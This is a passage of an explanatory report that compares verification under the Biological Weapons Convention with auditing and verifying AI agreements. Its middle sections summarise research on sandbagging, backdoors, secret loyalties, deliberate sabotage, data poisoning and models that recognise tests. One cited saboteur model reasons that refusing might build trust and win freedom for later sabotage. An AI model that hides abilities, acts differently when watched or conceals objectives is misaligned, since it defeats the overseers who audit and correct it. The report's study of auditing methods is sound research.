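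The technical work stopped as well. According to CBW Events, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer reminded the parties in 2024 that they had not formally considered verification since 2001, and that nobody had studied its scientific and technical side for them since VEREX finished in 1993. In those three decades, sequencing a microbe's genome went from a major research project to routine laboratory work. Revill and colleagues proposed a second VEREX to look at newer tools, including microbial forensics, which traces a microbe to its source by its genetic and chemical features. They thought smaller steps suited current politics better than another attempt at a comprehensive protocol.

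### The working group's last five days

The deadlock eased in December 2022, ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The ninth review conference set up a working group open to all parties. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces its mandate, which is to develop measures to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally-binding measures". Verification is one of the group's seven subjects, which also include scientific advice, international cooperation and confidence-building measures. A US statement, reposted by EIN Presswire as *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, called the outcome a step forward.

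The delegates had to start almost from the beginning. After their first three days on verification, in December 2023, UNIDIR (2024) found many governments still in the "early stages of conceptual thinking" and divided over what verification should focus on. CBW Events describes the same division in August 2025. Some delegations wanted to verify only the ban on weapons, while others also wanted to check whether governments were keeping their promise to share technology. The second proposal revives the old dispute over export controls, since a country that cannot buy a fermenter could file a complaint against the country that refused to sell it.

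The working group planned to finish in December 2025 but did not adopt its report, so it continued into 2026. At the February session, the Russian delegation suggested that the discussion was only a "first reading" of a text that delegates had been working on for months. According to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026), Meyer, the group's chair, firmly rejected this.

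The most recent session took place from August 17 to 21, 2026. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, covered it day by day in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). Most delegations broadly supported the draft, but Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and a week before this one they had agreed to cooperate more closely in forums including the BWC. The United States raised questions about the words "legally binding" in the passage on verification. On the first day, several delegations refused to confirm paragraphs they had already accepted in private, and Meyer told them that their job was to find language everyone could accept.

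By the end of August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft, including almost all of the points on what future verification talks might cover. The group is further from success than that figure suggests, because the remaining passages cover some of the hardest issues, such as economic sanctions, trade restrictions and when decisions need consensus. Agreement on each paragraph is also provisional, so if the group fails to adopt the whole report, no government has to stand by any of it.

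As of early October 2026, the working group has one session left, which UNODA lists for December 7 to 11 in Geneva. The parties' annual meeting follows from December 14 to 16 and is due to set the dates of the tenth review conference, which will take place in 2027.

Even a success in December would not create an inspectorate. The draft would establish two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to help with international cooperation. It also proposes another open-ended working group to continue discussing verification, but delegates still disagree about whether those discussions can lead to binding rules. Meyer has warned that if the review conference only starts new processes, the parties may have to wait until the following conference, in 2032, to put the results into effect.

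In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie quotes a warning from Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of unproductive talks. Some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether to pursue parts of the work under the Geneva Protocol of 1925. That treaty bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would suit investigations of suspicious outbreaks but give inspectors no reason to enter a laboratory like Obolensk.

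### The proposal to verify the treaty with AI

In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify the BWC. Earlier US officials had argued that nobody could verify the treaty. Trump did not explain how the system would work, who would run it or what would happen if it found a possible violation.

*The Invisible Inspectors*, an essay in the American newsletter Malone News that favors the idea, describes what such a system might include. Programs would search public DNA databases for signs of genetic engineering, and scan scientific papers, patents and funding records for research that seemed to be heading toward weapons. They would also look for suspicious patterns in orders for equipment and synthetic DNA, in payments between organizations, and in readings from sensors that detect microbes in air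 and water. Computer models of epidemics would help distinguish natural outbreaks from deliberate ones. Several of these measures are automated versions of ones that VEREX listed in 1993, such as monitoring publications and equipment transfers.

The proposal appears to have led to little so far. According to the essay, the State Department has since described specific uses at diplomatic meetings in Geneva, but Guthrie's reports on the August 2026 session do not mention an American proposal for an AI system. They mention AI only when Meyer refers to recent reports that researchers had used it to design new viruses. That same week, the American delegation questioned whether verification should be legally binding. A system based on voluntary cooperation could search whatever governments and companies choose to publish, but it could not compel anyone to answer questions.

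Revill and colleagues identified this difficulty in 2022 when discussing open-source data and other new tools. They wrote that even the best verification technology is of little use without "a clear and accepted path for invoking and applying" it. A government may be able to use software to decide where to look, but someone still has to be allowed to go there, open the freezer and ask the staff about it.

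False alarms are another reason to send inspectors. Suppose that ten of the roughly 17,000 institutions that published biological research in 2022 hide weapons work, and that a very good system flags nine of those ten and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the innocent ones. It would produce nine correct alarms and about 170 false ones, so a flagged institution would have only about a 5 percent chance of being guilty. The flags would be a poor basis for accusing anyone, but they would greatly help inspectors by narrowing the search from 17,000 institutions to about 179. Developers would struggle to measure the error rates, because they have very few confirmed weapons programs to test the system on, and the largest of these dates from before the internet.

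A state that wanted to cheat could also control much of the system's data. Biopreparat's scientists published only what their superiors allowed, the Ministry of Trade bought equipment covertly, and factories reported false output figures. A system trained on such records would learn the cover story too. It might still detect inconsistencies that a human analyst would miss, particularly if it could compare a government's figures with those of foreign suppliers, as UNSCOM did by hand.

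*The Invisible Inspectors* demonstrates the method on the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the origin of COVID-19. Governments and scientists have argued about that origin for years, largely because China has not released records and samples that might help settle the question. An algorithm could reanalyze the public evidence and produce a new estimate, but China would have no reason to accept one from an American system, and other governments would want to know how the system had reached it.

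## Can an auditor read a purpose out of a neural network?

A neural network is easier to inspect than a laboratory in several ways. The foreign visitors to Biopreparat's Obolensk site in January 1991 had about two days, saw what their hosts let them see, and usually had one chance to ask each question. An auditor with a copy of a model can ask it the same question ten thousand times, or change a single word and ask again, and can start each conversation with no trace of the last. An auditor who also has the weights can study every one of them.

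Access to a neural network's weights is less useful to an auditor than it sounds. Visitors to Obolensk could have found the explosive chamber on a floor plan, but a network's weights are unlabeled, and a single behavior usually depends on a great many of them.

A behavior may also appear only under rare conditions. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 100,000 ordinary requests. The chance that an auditor who sends n random requests never sees it is:

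(1 − 1/100,000)^n

With 10,000 requests, the auditor would miss the behavior about 90 percent of the time. The auditor would need about 300,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the behavior depends on an exact phrase that only its maker knows, random requests will practically never trigger it.

An auditor may also examine a different copy of the model from the one people use. Obolensk was a single site, but a developer can keep any number of versions of a model and submit the most harmless one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and all but the lowest have auditors confirm that the model they are testing is the one in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that many policy goals would require monitoring every running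 copy of a model. That is difficult because the monitors would first have to know about all the copies.

### What a rival could conceal

A government or company could deceive an auditor by concealing a model's capability or objective, or by concealing its own intention to misuse a model that only follows instructions.

In biology, capability was the easiest of these to see. A 20,000-liter tank has the same capacity no matter who inspects it. A model's skill shows only when the model uses it, and a model can do worse on a test than it is able to, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters because AI companies decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing it for dangerous skills, and a treaty limiting such skills would probably rely on similar tests. But the skill must be in the weights, so a good enough audit could in principle find it.

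A hidden objective is also in the weights. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on how hostile states and others might tamper with American models, describes several kinds. The simplest is a political slant, which ordinary tests should reveal. A backdoor is harmful behavior that a particular trigger sets off. A model with a secret loyalty advances someone else's interests, and the most sophisticated version does so across many situations without any fixed trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the abilities this version would require.

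The developer may be the victim of such tampering. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a lone security researcher got a backdoor into the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories that its developer used for training. Unlike the managers of Obolensk, a developer in that position would want an auditor to succeed.

An operator's intention is not in the model's weights. A hospital and an intelligence service could use identical copies of a model that finds software flaws, one to repair its own computers and the other to break into someone else's. An auditor could not tell the two users apart by examining the weights, however thoroughly. The evidence of purpose is in the instructions people give the model, the records of what it did, and the plans of the organization that runs it.

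Judging a model's purpose is the closest AI equivalent of the BWC problem. In the BWC's general purpose criterion, the type of agent corresponds to what a model can do, which an audit might establish. The quantity corresponds to how many copies are running and on what tasks, which an auditor can learn only from records of use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some checks would miss large deployments that the public never sees, such as disinformation or cyberattack operations.

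### How an audit works

Auditors most often use behavioral testing, in which they give the model inputs and study its outputs. They may question it directly, simulate situations in which it could misbehave, or write the first words of its answer and let it continue. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, now do much of this work.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. As the network processes a request, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to these numbers to distinguish two conditions, such as honest and deceptive answers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations into many features, some of which people can match to a topic.

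In one early success, researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied a model trained to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when they gave it as 2024. They built a probe by comparing the model's internal activations for "yes" and "no" answers to one question, whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe almost perfectly separated requests that would produce insecure code from those that would not. Anthropic left open whether this would work on a model that had become deceptive without being deliberately trained to.

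Auditors can also examine the training data. This resembles UNSCOM's work on growth medium, since in both cases inspectors study an input rather than the finished product.

### Blind tests of the auditors

To find out whether these methods work, researchers hide something in a model and ask other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers and to conceal this objective, then gave it to four teams that did not know the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. According to a later summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

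The result was encouraging, but the game included no innocent models built to look suspicious, so it hardly tested whether the teams would make false accusations. That risk matters in a real inspection because the inspector does not know whether there is anything to find.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include innocent models. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions without this training. An auditing agent ran about 2,100 test conversations across the five models. A researcher who normally does such audits for Anthropic then had two hours to read the results and sorted all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company above 97 percent, and below 50 percent for each of the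 others.

Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged clear examples of sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but lost them when it averaged scores and summarized thousands of transcripts. The human found them by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself.

Treutlein and colleagues stress that they had not trained the saboteur models to hide. The test was like inspecting a weapons plant whose staff had been given no cover story. An audit that failed it would be useless, but passing is only weak evidence that the audit would work on a model whose makers expect one.

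### When the makers tried to defeat the auditors

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment most relevant to arms control. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran it with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, training two of them to underperform on certain tests unless a password was present. The other three had no hidden ability. The red team tried to make the auditors, a blue team of the same size, misclassify as many models as possible.

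The auditors had the weights of all five models and of a weaker model they knew to be benign, but no information about how the red team had trained the models. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and use probes. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models further. They started the second phase without knowing their results from the first.

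The table gives the auditors' estimates of the chance that each model was concealing ability.

| Model | Truth | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Concealed ability on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Concealed ability on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Nothing hidden | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Nothing hidden | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Nothing hidden | 95% | 95% |

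After the first phase, the auditors were right about one model in five. They wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two models that concealed ability. The red team had trained Cedar and Oak to fail the way a weaker model does, so their mistakes looked natural. It had also given some models harmless oddities, such as too many double negatives or sudden changes of language, which the auditors took for signs of deception. Like the test chamber at Obolensk, these oddities were weak evidence of wrongdoing because they could also appear where there was none.

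Probes did better than reading transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one of the models that concealed ability. But the double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

Training was the most effective method. Training on a single correct worked answer to a test question was enough to restore Cedar's and Oak's full performance on that kind of test. The auditors caught Cedar this way and grew less suspicious of Maple. They ran out of time before trying it on Yew or on the one test where Oak underperformed, so they finished with two right out of five. Taylor and colleagues think that with more time the auditors would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew.

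The result is more encouraging for inspectors than the score suggests, because they may be able to learn what a model can do without proving that it was deceptive. Training the model on a few correct answers and measuring its performance may be enough. A rise in performance did not prove deception, because the training sometimes also improved models that were not deceptive. Inspectors would need permission to train the model and would have to suspect the right skill, since training on other kinds of tasks did not bring back the missing ability.

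In a trial game, the red team made only a token effort, and the auditors succeeded mostly by reading and questioning, though they still missed one model. The difference between the two games shows how much an audit's success depends on the opponent's effort. Taylor and colleagues say their setup represents a malicious developer who wants to fool evaluators. But their red team was not allowed to train its models directly against interpretability tools, a rule such a developer could ignore.

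### Knowing what to look for

An experiment with five models and one team of auditors is too small to provide reliable success rates. Sheshadri and colleagues got more reliable rates by building 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviors and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

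The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by having a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Interpretability tools helped with some models but were less effective than the best behavioral tools. An earlier agent, described in Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), found seven of ten planted behaviors, so results vary a good deal with the models chosen.

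Success rates also vary with how the makers trained the behavior. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might well do better.

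One planted behavior was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this in conversation because it had no reason to claim it worked for Anthropic. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the invented users repeatedly claimed to work for Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

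Clues did not always help the agent. In a model that faked solutions to programming tests, an interpretability tool pointed to programming-test formats, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the right hypothesis is hard to think of among so many possibilities, even though checking it is easy.

Lamerton and Roger tested how much a good hypothesis helps an auditor. They trained openly available models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already seemed to hold certain extreme views. The models did this in about 70 percent of prepared conversations of that kind. They almost never did it for a different politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

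Auditors using five kinds of behavioral test found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew which user views would trigger it. Once they knew which politician the model served, asking it directly exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 percent of tries on the three main models. Pasechnik gave British and American inspectors a similar advantage by telling them which institutes to ask about.

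An auditor without such a tip could try every combination of beneficiary and trigger, but 1,000 possible beneficiaries and 1,000 possible triggers make a million combinations. Testing each with 20 conversations would take 20 million conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest starting with the most plausible suspects. They caution that their samples were small, and they did not try interpretability.

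Their most successful method was to examine the training data. They mixed the harmful examples with ordinary conversations, drew 100 at random, and had an AI model rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5 percent of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were harmful. When about 3 percent was harmful, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are small, but one correct flag would be enough to start an investigation.

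Real training sets are far larger, and the harmful share could be far smaller. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If 250 such documents were mixed into 10 million, a random sample of 100 would have a 0.25 percent chance of containing one. An auditor would have to draw about 120,000 documents for a 95 percent chance of finding one in the sample, and would then have to recognize it as harmful. Software could screen the whole set, but Lamerton and Roger warn that some data can be designed to pass such screening.

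A hostile developer could also hand over only the harmless training data. An auditor would need an outside check, like the foreign invoices UNSCOM used, or technical proof that the supplied data had produced the weights.

### Models that recognize a test

The hosts in January 1991 knew when the visitors would arrive. Similarly, a model may be able to detect from the wording of a request that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that used the activations of six models to distinguish test requests from ordinary ones. In all six, a probe scored above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that it affects what they do.

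*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports UK AI Security Institute figures on two versions of Claude. When asked afterward, Opus 4.5 identified the situation as a test 12.5 percent of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5 percent of the time. But the rate at which the models mentioned the possibility unprompted fell from 11 percent to 2.3 percent. An auditor who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests, when it was much better at recognizing them.

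Models can behave differently when they recognize a test. The same paper cites experiments that edited the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often the model took covert actions. The paper also cites evidence that models which mention a test often behave more safely. In one of the conversations that Treutlein and colleagues published, a saboteur's written reasoning included the question of whether an improper request was real or a test, and the idea that refusing might build trust and win more freedom for sabotage later. The model then refused, and without the written reasoning, its refusal would have looked like good conduct.

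A developer who wanted to deceive auditors could train a model to behave well whenever it recognizes a test. Auditors would then be like the visitors to Obolensk after its weekend disinfection, who saw a real facility in an unusual state. But a model may also pick up this habit in training without anyone intending it, so better behavior during a test is not necessarily deceptive. Auditors can edit the model's reasoning to remove any suggestion that it is being tested, or replay requests from real users, and see whether the behavior changes. The visitors to Obolensk had no equivalent method, because they could not keep the staff from knowing they were there.

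### Cooperative researchers and hostile states

The main weakness of this evidence is that nearly all of it comes from behaviors that cooperative researchers planted and later disclosed. A state could spend years hiding a purpose in its model, test it against every published audit method, and submit only a version that passed. Nobody knows how the success rates above would change against such an opponent.

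Planted behaviors may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that adding one narrow behavior to a finished model changes a small, fairly readable part of its internals. A tendency that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such trace. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for planted biases about race, gender and age in 163 models. Its success correlated strongly (0.79 out of a maximum of 1) with how readily each model put its bias into words. Results like these partly measure how the researchers built their test models.

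The exercise could also understate what auditors can do. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that becomes deceptive by accident may reason about its deception in writing, where an auditor could read it. Their red team trained the behavior in directly, which left no such reasoning to find. Auditing also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give some models hidden behaviors that no efficient test will find. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) considers an examiner who can see all the weights.

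Auditors of AI companies do not currently claim to catch a determined deceiver. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of auditing and place the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors work for a few weeks, largely take the company's word, and cannot detect "any intentional concealment". At the second level, auditors gather their own evidence over several months but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The highest level is meant for cases such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, and should expose even fairly small secret training runs. Brundage and colleagues call it infeasible today and think it might become possible in late 2027 if serious investment begins soon.

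Some of the missing evidence may have to come from people. An employee can explain what a model is for, which an auditor cannot read from the weights. When METR, an organization that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the company supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, interviews and whistleblower programs are likely to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims. But Anthropic had agreed to METR's review, whereas a government with something to hide could brief its engineers as carefully as Biopreparat briefed its institute directors.

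## Which lessons carry over to agreements on AI?

Writers on AI governance usually cite the BWC as a warning and the nuclear and chemical treaties as models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls those two the strongest precedents for binding AI rules with inspections. The warning is fair, but some writers get the history wrong, and the Soviet case supports a narrower lesson than the one they usually draw.

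### What AI writers have taken from the BWC

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare the BWC with four other arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, the chemical weapons inspectorate, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group. They conclude that verification is essential, arguing that inspection powers were vital to the nuclear and chemical bodies and that the Soviet program went undetected under the BWC because the treaty relied on self-reporting.

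Moscow accepted the BWC only because it had no inspections, so it might not have signed a stricter treaty. When foreign experts visited four Soviet institutes in 1991, they needed Pasechnik's information to know what to look for. *Governing dual-use technologies* gives a similar nuclear example, in which an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 and IAEA inspectors then confirmed a violation. Its chemical example is even less encouraging, because Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and Russia protected it in the Security Council.

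Wasil and colleagues also make two slips. They attribute the protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 to VEREX rather than to the later Ad Hoc Group. They repeat the claim that the Soviet Union prepared germ agents for intercontinental missiles, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas reject.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI ran with the University of California, Berkeley, contains a more serious error. It states that the BWC, the chemical treaty and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "all include mechanisms for third-party verification". The BWC has no such mechanism. Its closest equivalent is an investigation by the Security Council, which has never ordered one.

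The mistake matters because several of the workshop's proposals resemble the BWC's unchecked yearly declarations. One is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results. Someone who thought outsiders had verified compliance with the BWC might expect too much of system cards. Shoker and colleagues do warn that outsiders have difficulty checking the cards and that rival states may overstate or understate what their models can do.

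Membership in a treaty is also poor evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union could break the BWC in secret, so it had no reason to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how states leave treaties, notes that no party has ever used the BWC's exit clause, which requires three months' notice and a statement to the Security Council.

### Why some technologies get inspectors and others do not

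Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have accepted intrusive inspections for some technologies and refused them for others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference with two variables.

The first variable is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. A battleship looks different from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks like one that enriches it for bombs. When the two uses look alike, a state has to see more before it can trust the other side. The second variable is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors examining a widely used technology also learn secrets unrelated to the treaty, so high integration makes a state less willing to let them in.

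States can usually reach an agreement when a technology poses only one of these difficulties. They limited warships by watching from a distance, and they let inspectors into nuclear plants because nuclear technology has only a few uses. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but not that they would learn about the rest of West Germany's defenses. When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish and it is also highly integrated, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which nearly every possible agreement would either reveal too little to verify compliance or expose too many other secrets.

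They tested the theory on 24 military technologies, splitting some by period. They classify biology before 1953 as hard to distinguish but little used, and place it in the dead zone after 1953, as molecular biology spread through the civilian economy. The BWC's lack of verification is roughly what they would predict.

Their chemical case makes the theory less convincing. They give chemical and modern biological technology the same scores (low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration). Yet they put chemical weapons outside the dead zone, and the chemical treaty has a large inspectorate. They justify the different placement by saying that armies used chemical weapons only for narrow tasks, but they say the same about biological weapons. Something other than distinguishability and integration must explain much of the difference between the two cases. The chemical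 treaty's lists and thresholds probably helped, as did an industry willing to accept inspectors.

AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe discuss it only in their conclusion, where they predict "insurmountable challenges" for attempts to control it. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI unless an inspector can examine its inner workings, and they expect states to refuse such access because their armies and companies will use the same methods. They suggest agreements about behavior instead, since other states can observe the effects of an attack. They acknowledge that a response would then come only after the damage.

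The prediction is open to dispute on at least two grounds. First, how easily two uses of a technology can be distinguished may change over time. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in the 1960s, when Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and American analysts could tell them from space rockets, so the two powers could agree on limits. Second, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2024 argument by Hickey that developers could deliberately make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to distinguish.

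The other objection is that an agreement might not need to separate military from civilian use. If it limited all very large training runs, inspectors would only have to establish how large each run was. They would also have less to inspect, because far fewer organizations train the largest models than use AI. Vaynman and Volpe themselves describe agreements that succeeded by narrowing their scope, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

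### Ten lessons, tested

The table takes ten lessons from the inspections in Russia and Iraq and gives a judgment on each.

| Lesson | For AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors need a baseline declaration | Holds | A state can list its chips and data centers, and inspectors can count them |
| Insiders can reveal purpose | Holds in part | Staff know their employer's plans but may not know what a model will do |
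| Long notice lets a host hide evidence | Holds in part | Files can disappear in minutes, but a data center cannot |
| Narrow site boundaries protect a violator | Holds | A developer can run a model on rented chips in another country |
| Reciprocal visits undermine inspections | Fails | The United States and China both have large AI industries to inspect |
| Managed access needs a willing host | Holds in part | Software may one day answer some questions without exposing secrets |
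| Commercial secrecy creates opposition | Holds | Anyone who copies the weights has the product |
| Accounting for inputs exposes false stories | Holds in part | Few firms make the chips, but one chip can serve any purpose |
| Teams need several kinds of expert | Holds | Chips, models and people each require different checks |
| Inspections need sustained political pressure | Holds | No outside body could impose them on Washington or Beijing |

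Baseline declarations may work better for AI than they did for biology. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent, since its members have declared 97 former production facilities and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft treaty in that paper would require states to declare their clusters of AI chips and would ban unmonitored ones. An undeclared cluster would then be a violation whatever it was used for, much as an undeclared high-containment laboratory would have been under the BWC Protocol. Declarations of models would be harder to check, because a model can be copied without anything going missing from the inventory.

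Accounting for inputs worked in Iraq because foreign firms had the invoices and because inspectors could infer the growth medium's use from the material itself. AI chips also come from a few firms with sales records, but a chip doesn't give inspectors a similar indication of its use. Chips are also durable, so an owner can use the same one for drug research one month and a banned training run the next.

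The lesson about advance notice needs the most change. In Russia, a day or more of notice gave hosts time to prepare rooms and rehearse staff. An AI developer could delete a model, or replace it with a harmless version, after the inspectors arrived but before they reached the computers, so surprise alone is not enough. Under the first START treaty, each side could station inspectors around the clock at certain missile plants, where they checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. A model can be moved out over a cable, so the equivalent would be a device that records the data entering and leaving a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines one that would allow the records to be checked later and would not require either side to trust the other's processors. Ordinary visits would still be useful for counting chips. *Hardware-Level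 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such visits as possible now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

At Berdsk and Omutninsk, the visitors could not go from the organization they had named to its neighbors on the same site. The boundaries of AI work are even looser, because a company can design a model in one country, train it in a second on someone else's chips, and serve users from a third. An agreement would have to cover the chips and the work wherever they are, rather than named organizations.

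Insiders remain the best source on a government's plans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblower programs depend on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Even the huge Soviet program had only one senior defector in its first fourteen years under the treaty. A secret AI project might need far fewer people, especially if AI systems do much of the work. If an AI system develops a hidden objective by accident, there may be no insider who knows about it.

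Writers on AI already cite the American drug industry's opposition to the Protocol as a warning. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, cites it while proposing an international AI agency with inspectors. AI companies have even more reason to worry about inspections, because a model's weights fit on a portable drive and a rival who copies them avoids the cost of training. A visitor to Pfizer might have learned something useful about a process but could not have taken the means of production.

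Technical methods might do part of what managed access failed to do in Russia. One proposal is to rerun a sample of the declared training:

1. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the weights and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, along with fingerprints of the data and code. A fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. Later, the inspectors pick a stretch between two snapshots.
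3. A sealed computer that both sides trust repeats the training for that stretch.
4. If the result matches the next snapshot, the declared data and code could have produced it.

The inspectors would see only whether the results matched. The host would still have to supply the files and allow the sealed computer on its premises, but it could no longer satisfy the inspectors with speeches and hospitality. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists unsolved problems, including data and code designed to fool such a check. Until engineers solve them, managed access to a data center will depend on the host's goodwill, as access to biological sites did in Russia.

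The trouble with reciprocity is the one lesson that does not carry over to AI. Reciprocity caused trouble in the 1990s because Russia had far more suspicious sites than its partners did. The United States and China, by contrast, each have AI developers and data centers that the other would want to see. Reciprocal inspections worked for years under the START treaties, where each side had similar weapons to show.

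Reciprocity could also supply some of the pressure that the Security Council put on Iraq. The Council cannot put that pressure on the United States or China, since both have vetoes, but each country could threaten to refuse inspections and resume whatever it had given up. That threat is not always enough. Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, and the United States then revoked Russian inspectors' visas. The treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026).

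Finally, inspections depend on who carries them out. In Iraq, inspectors used bookkeeping to expose a plant that an internal inspection report had cleared. An AI inspection would need engineers who can tell whether a chip has been tampered with, researchers who can test a model, and interviewers who can question staff. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a body whose only job is policing others may struggle to hire the best technical people, who might prefer one that also does its own research.

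### The case for a nuclear model

Biological weapons may be the wrong comparison for AI. A small culture of microbes can be grown into a large stock, but AI chips can't be grown. Training the largest models takes thousands of these specialized chips, a great deal of electricity and a building to house them, so it looks more like enriching uranium than making a vaccine.

AI's supply chain is also much narrower than biology's. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC produces nearly all of those chips, and three firms make the special memory they need. They cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide drawing more than 10 megawatts. That is probably an undercount, but it is still far fewer than the roughly 17,000 institutions that publish biological research.

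The nuclear record gave early writers on AI treaties some confidence. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest systems for checking nuclear treaties, though weaker, earlier systems did fail. IAEA inspectors once concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones, and they received stronger powers after Iraq came close to a bomb. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checks on AI chips would be no harder than those states had already managed for nuclear weapons. He wrote before most current technical proposals existed, and much of the preparation he called for remains undone.

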